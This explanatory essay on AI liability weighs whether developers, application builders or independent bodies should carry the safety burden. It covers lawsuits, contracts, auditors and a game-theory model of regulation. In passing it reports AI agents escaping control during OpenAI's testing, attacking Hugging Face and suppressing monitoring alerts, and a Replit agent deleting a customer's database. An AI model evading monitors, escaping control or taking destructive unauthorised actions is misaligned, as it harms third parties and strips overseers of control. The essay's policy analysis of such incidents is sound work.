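If Anthropic only supplies a model through Bedrock, its connection with the tutor company is much weaker than the one Garcia alleged. The connection would be stronger if Anthropic's engineers had helped write the tutor's instructions for children. The rule could therefore discourage developers from giving small builders the help they need. A developer that gives every customer the same written safety guidance probably runs less legal risk than one that works on a particular product, although working on the product may do more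 for the children who use it.

Most other lawsuits don't test the boundary between developer and builder, because they concern ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is both. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) counts seven product liability cases filed against OpenAI that month over psychological harm. By November 2026, at least eight states were also suing over ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces Florida's case, which also names Sam Altman personally.

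### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and other incidents during its internal training and testing. These happened before any product reached a customer, so there was no application builder to blame, and the people at risk had never agreed to use the models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a much older idea covering conduct that harms a whole community. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International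 Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are incidents the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri points to the detailed reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support OpenAI's claim that it was singled out for a common problem, though a court may not regard a common practice as a safe one. The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI discovered the incident: California says OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, while OpenAI says an internal security alert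 started its investigation.

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, require the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. It might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Unless the total is far higher, the order and the loss of profits are the greater threat to OpenAI.

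The claim about misleading statements may matter most for companies that publish safety evidence. California argues that OpenAI deceived the public when it promised secure test environments and robust monitoring. If a court agrees, a system card or safety policy could create liability whenever a company's practice falls short of it. This would make such documents more trustworthy, but it might also make them vaguer, because lawyers would prefer promises that nobody can prove false.

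Disclosing incidents carries a similar risk. Part of California's case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its internal agents had managed to suppress monitoring alerts. Withholding information is also risky, as the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information on all its incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". No court has ruled on any of these claims. A settlement, like the one in Garcia's case, may leave the law as uncertain as before.

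### What contracts can shift

The companies in a supply chain have usually divided the risk by contract before a court decides anything. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Model developers commonly indemnify business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They rarely promise to pay if an AI tutor gives a child dangerous advice. The builder often has to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the builder's product or from a breach of the developer's use policy.

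A cap on liability can matter even more. Suppose the tutor company's contract limits its supplier's liability to one year's fees, or $50,000, and a court orders the company to pay an injured pupil $2 million. Even if the model caused the whole problem, the company can recover only 2.5% of the award from the supplier. A small company could go bankrupt over a fault it had no way to fix.

Usage policies also shift risk to builders. If the developer forbids use by children without certain protections, and the tutor company omits one, the company may lose both its indemnity and its access to the model. A builder should keep evidence that it followed the policy, and check the policy again whenever it changes models.

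Contracts between companies don't bind the pupil. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, so a disclaimer in the tutor's terms wouldn't defeat the family's claim in the EU. It does let a manufacturer agree to waive its right to recover damages from a small software supplier. This helps a small firm that sells a content filter to a large company. The tutor company is a small manufacturer with a much larger supplier. It needs an assurance that it can recover damages from that supplier, and has to negotiate for one.

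Under Article 25, the AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The article concerns information and technical assistance rather than who pays damages. The terms could still help a small builder, which has a better chance of getting test results or access to logs if it can cite an official text than if it drafts its own clause.

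### Whether auditors can be liable

An evaluator that overlooks a weakness doesn't usually count as the maker of a defective product, because an evaluation is a service. Its client can sue for breach of contract if the work was careless, though the contract may limit the damages. People outside the contract have a harder time recovering their losses. American courts have long been reluctant to make accountants pay everyone who relied on a careless audit, because the number of claims could be almost unlimited, but they are more willing to do so when the accountant knew that a particular group would rely on the work. A school that read a published summary would have a weaker claim than one for which the evaluator had prepared the report.

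Courts may be stricter when people are physically injured. In France, courts have found the certification company TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants whose manufacturer, PIP, had secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV had certified PIP's quality system and argued that PIP had deceived it. An AI evaluator that certified a developer's controls without checking them against the developer's records could face a similar claim, but courts would first have to decide how much checking the evaluator had promised to do.

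The Illinois law requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results, but it sets no fine for an auditor who gets them wrong. Existing law on negligence and fraud still applies. More liability would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from the companies that pay them. It could also drive away small non-profit evaluators, which can't afford to defend a lawsuit by the victims of a cyberattack. The work would then go to large firms that have insurance but less experience of AI. A legislature could limit this effect by making auditors liable for dishonesty or gross carelessness but not for an honest misjudgement. That seems fair while nobody agrees on how to measure the risks.

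## Where should the main burden of safety lie?

The people who write laws and contracts on who pays for a harm first have to decide who should do the most to prevent it. Some would give that responsibility to model developers, some to the organisations closest to the user, and some to independent bodies.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers two useful terms for this argument. Safety engineers have traditionally worked on downstream safety, assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads and in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns dangers that don't belong to any one application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb.

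### The case for model developers

A developer has the training data, the specialists and the money. When it repairs a weakness in a model, every product that uses the new version benefits. If a thousand builders each had to write a filter for the same weakness, they would repeat one another's work, and attackers could still look for the weakest filter. According to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supporters of placing the main burden on developers also argue that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so it is most efficient to prevent them in the model.

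Some harms also occur before any builder is involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no builder or school could have intervened. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many policy proposals don't confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. A rule that begins only when a product reaches customers would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The American state laws that concentrate on the largest developers avoid this problem.

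The main drawback of acting upstream is that restrictions can block legitimate uses along with harmful ones. If a developer stops its model from discussing poisons, toxicology teachers can't get answers any more than poisoners can. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that heavy restrictions could make models too cautious about sensitive topics to be good educational tools.

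Developers can reply that they don't have to treat every customer alike. OpenAI already gives approved security researchers models that refuse less, and applies stricter limits to users under 18. This works when a developer can find out who the customer is, but it doesn't help much when the right answer depends on circumstances the developer can't see, such as what happened in a classroom that morning.

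### The case for the point of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that a model usually lacks the information needed to recognise misuse. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. It also lacks the information to tell whether a question is part of somebody's homework.

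Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to operate where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests, as it mainly concerns misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and they think the tradeoff is worthwhile. A developer can therefore sometimes sensibly refuse a type of request from everyone without knowing the context,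 if doing so causes little harm.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless, so the two sides differ mostly over how much effort that work deserves.

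The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends making deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks of particular uses of AI, but not systemic risks, which extend well beyond any single use. A school, for example, would have to consider what could go wrong when its pupils use an AI tutor, but not whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. American federal agencies already work in a similar way, under guidance that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration kept.

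The essay argues that making each component safer may not prevent the harm. It compares AI policy to the response to Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. The authorities focused on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although poor public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a better filter in the homework tutor would do little to help a distressed pupil if nobody at the school read its alerts.

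But the organisation closest to the pupil may have the least ability to act. A school can't retrain a model, and a small builder can't easily find the weaknesses it has inherited from one. The essay suggests shared infrastructure because deployers include small businesses and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These measures would reduce the burden on schools, but somebody would still have to pay for the infrastructure.

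### The case for independent bodies

Developers and builders both earn money from releasing products, so neither is an ideal judge of whether a product is safe enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites research on other industries which found that companies lack independence, which is a particular weakness in monitoring, and that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want.

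Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer can be better off not knowing how its model could be misused. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can train it to stop, and so avoid bad publicity. But if it built the best hacking system it could around the model and found that the system worked, it might have no way to prevent such use, and would then have to admit that it released the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of red-teaming and to use it as an early warning, so that others can prepare defences.

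Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should create both rules and the institutions that can write and apply them. She discusses registering the most capable models, registering and identifying autonomous agents, and regulatory markets. In a regulatory market, the government decides what results private regulators must achieve, licenses those regulators, and requires companies to hire one. Agent identification might have helped Hugging Face discover sooner whose agents were attacking it, provided the agents still carried their identification after escaping a test.

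Independent bodies depend heavily on the companies they examine. Some scholars cited in the Knight essay consider company-led risk management the only realistic approach, because companies have far more expertise and resources than governments. Outsiders can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor note that, until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups with the same few funders.

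Making access compulsory, rather than by invitation, would answer part of this objection, because an outside body could see what it needed and criticise a company without fearing exclusion. Even then, independent bodies could take over only the evaluation, and the companies would still have to fix any problems.

### Why a weak rule on builders can backfire

Putting a modest safety duty on builders and none on developers could make a product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this could happen in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do.

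Their model has a regulator, a developer and a builder. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at 0, and events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the builder, both or neither.
2. The developer and the builder agree how to divide the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the builder gets 1 − δ.
3. The developer raises safety to a level β₀, or withdraws.
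4. The builder raises it further, to β₁, or withdraws. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, which makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company, and the profits are:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

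builder's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding any more would cost it more than it would earn. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the builder to bring the finished product's safety to at least 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. The rule lowers the product's safety to 0.40 because the developer now makes more profit by adding nothing. The builder must then supply the whole 0.40 or leave the market. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but its cost falls from 0.0625 to zero, so its profit rises to 0.20. The builder earns 0.20 and spends 0.16, so it stays.

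Without the rule, doing this would have reduced the developer's profit to 0.125, because the builder would have added only its usual 0.25. The rule guarantees more effort from the builder, and the developer can take advantage of that.

Applying the same formulas to other rules gives these results:

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Builder adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
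|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Builder 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50, builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a rule for the builder alone makes the product less safe if the minimum is above 0.375 and below 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. The paper's worked example uses a minimum of 0.49, which reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49. A strict rule for the builder alone makes the product safer, but here it leaves the builder with no profit.

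If regulation sets suitable safety minimums for both the developer and the builder, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. They couldn't achieve this by agreeing beforehand, because once the developer had invested, the builder would gain by doing less than it had promised, and the developer would expect that. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it lets each company rely on the other's contribution. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

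#### What the result depends on

The model's main assumption is that a unit of safety from the builder can replace a unit from the developer. This is sometimes true, as when either company could block the same insult. But a company that builds an AI tutor can't make up for the developer's poor testing of biological risks by writing better instructions for children. The model can't represent this difference because it treats safety as a single number.

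For a rule to reduce safety, the market must also reward safety before the rule exists. If customers paid only for performance, neither company would invest in safety, so a rule would have no investment to reduce. The model also assumes that the developer earns a share of revenue that grows with safety. If a developer instead charges builders for each request, its income depends less on the safety of any one product, so it may have less reason to invest in safety in the first place.

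The revenue split affects how often the problem arises. If the developer in the example received just a fifth of the revenue, the rule would backfire only for minimums between 0.45 and 0.50. Letting the companies bargain over the split doesn't remove the problem.

Laufer and colleagues prove that the result holds for this type of cost whenever both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. They also find that it never happens when the rule applies only to the developer. Their proofs cover one developer and one builder, without competitors. A real developer sells the same model to many builders, including some that no safety rule covers, and it could lose those customers if it cut back. Competition might therefore weaken the effect, though the paper leaves that question open.

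Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that his model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. He compares the danger to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He also thinks debates about which single company is best placed to prevent harm miss the point. His model is a good reason to give developers duties whenever builders have them. But it can't show which company should do which job, so regulators still have to ask who is best placed for each.

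### Where the positions part

Where the main burden should lie depends partly on how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. The model developer can block outputs that are harmful in almost any setting. When the same output could help one person and hurt another, someone closer to the user has to decide, unless refusing everyone would deprive people of very little.

Cost also affects who should bear the burden. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and giving responsibility to that party is one of Curl and Rozenshtein's seven considerations for designing AI rules. Suppose a developer could repair a weakness for $2 million, while each builder could work around it for $20,000. If 1,000 products need the protection, the builders would spend $20 million in total, so the developer should do the work. If the weakness matters only in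 50 products for children, the builders would spend $1 million, so leaving the work to them is cheaper.

Even the cheaper solution may be too expensive for a small company. Exempting small builders would protect their finances, but a tutor made by a company with five employees is no safer for a child. It would be better to separate doing the work from paying for it. For example, developers could fund a shared set of test conversations for every maker of children's products to use.

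A developer also can't prepare for a use it had no reason to expect, but it shouldn't escape responsibility just by forbidding a use in its contract. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay points out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when a contract or the law forbids it. By that standard, a developer that supplies toy makers should expect young children to talk to its model, whatever age limit its terms set.

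These considerations lead to different answers for different harms:

| | Help with a biological weapon | Reply to a pupil in distress | Agent that deletes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on context? | Partly, but most products can refuse advanced requests | Heavily: age, earlier messages, help available at school | Almost entirely: which data, and whether a copy exists |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | Developer | Builder and school, if the model recognises distress | Whoever controls the agent's permissions |
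| Can a small builder bear the cost? | No | Usually, with shared tests | Usually, with standard tools |
| Can the developer foresee it? | Yes | Yes, in general | Yes, but not which data is at risk |
| Who should do most? | Developer, with outside checks | Builder, with minimum duties for the developer | Builder, or the customer if it sets the permissions |

#### Help with a biological weapon

Narayanan and Kapoor use biological weapons as an example of a harm that developers can't prevent through the model alone. They argue that the relevant information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the weapon. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so the only way to guarantee that a model gives no help would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests.

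But developers can make an attack harder without being certain. A homework tutor loses almost nothing if its model refuses advanced questions about pathogens, and researchers who need answers can apply for verified access. The essay is also more than two years old, and Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known biological or chemical weapons. The point about materials still matters because laboratory suppliers can stop some attackers whom no AI company has noticed.

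The developer should carry the main burden here because an attacker can choose among thousands of products. If protection depended on application builders, an attacker could use one careless builder's product to get around the safeguards of all the others. The case for independent checks is also strongest here, since few builders could tell if the developer had judged its own results too generously. The developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before publishing the model, because it loses most of its control afterward.

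#### A tutor's reply to a pupil in distress

When a pupil tells an AI tutor that she can't cope any more, a good reply depends on her age, what she wrote earlier and who at her school can help. The company that makes the tutor can supply this context and alert the school without access to the model's internals, and at far less cost than training a model. The school then has to make sure someone responds.

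The developer still has an important part, because distressed children are foreseeable users of any general-purpose model. Training the model once to recognise their slang is probably cheaper than asking each builder to compensate.

Laufer and colleagues' warning is most relevant to this harm, because the developer's training and the builder's filter can partly replace each other. If a regulator required only a basic self-harm filter in tutors, a developer might put less effort into making the model's replies safe. A better rule would require the developer to show how its model responds to children in realistic conversations, and the builder to show that the finished tutor gets help to the pupil. Independent testers could check both.

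#### An agent that deletes data

The developer can train the model to respect limits and ask before deleting anything, but can't know which of a customer's databases holds the only copy of next month's invoices.

The builder can prevent the worst outcome by denying the agent permission to change live data, as Replit did after its agent deleted a customer's database. Separate databases, restricted permissions and backups are ordinary engineering, so even a small builder should be able to afford them. A customer that connects the agent to its own systems and grants the permissions should take over this duty if it has the skill. If the builder sells to people who can't program, it should set safe permissions for them.

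This protection is easier for an outside tester to check than a tutor's handling of distress. The tester tells the agent to delete a dummy record from the live database and sees whether the record is still there afterward.
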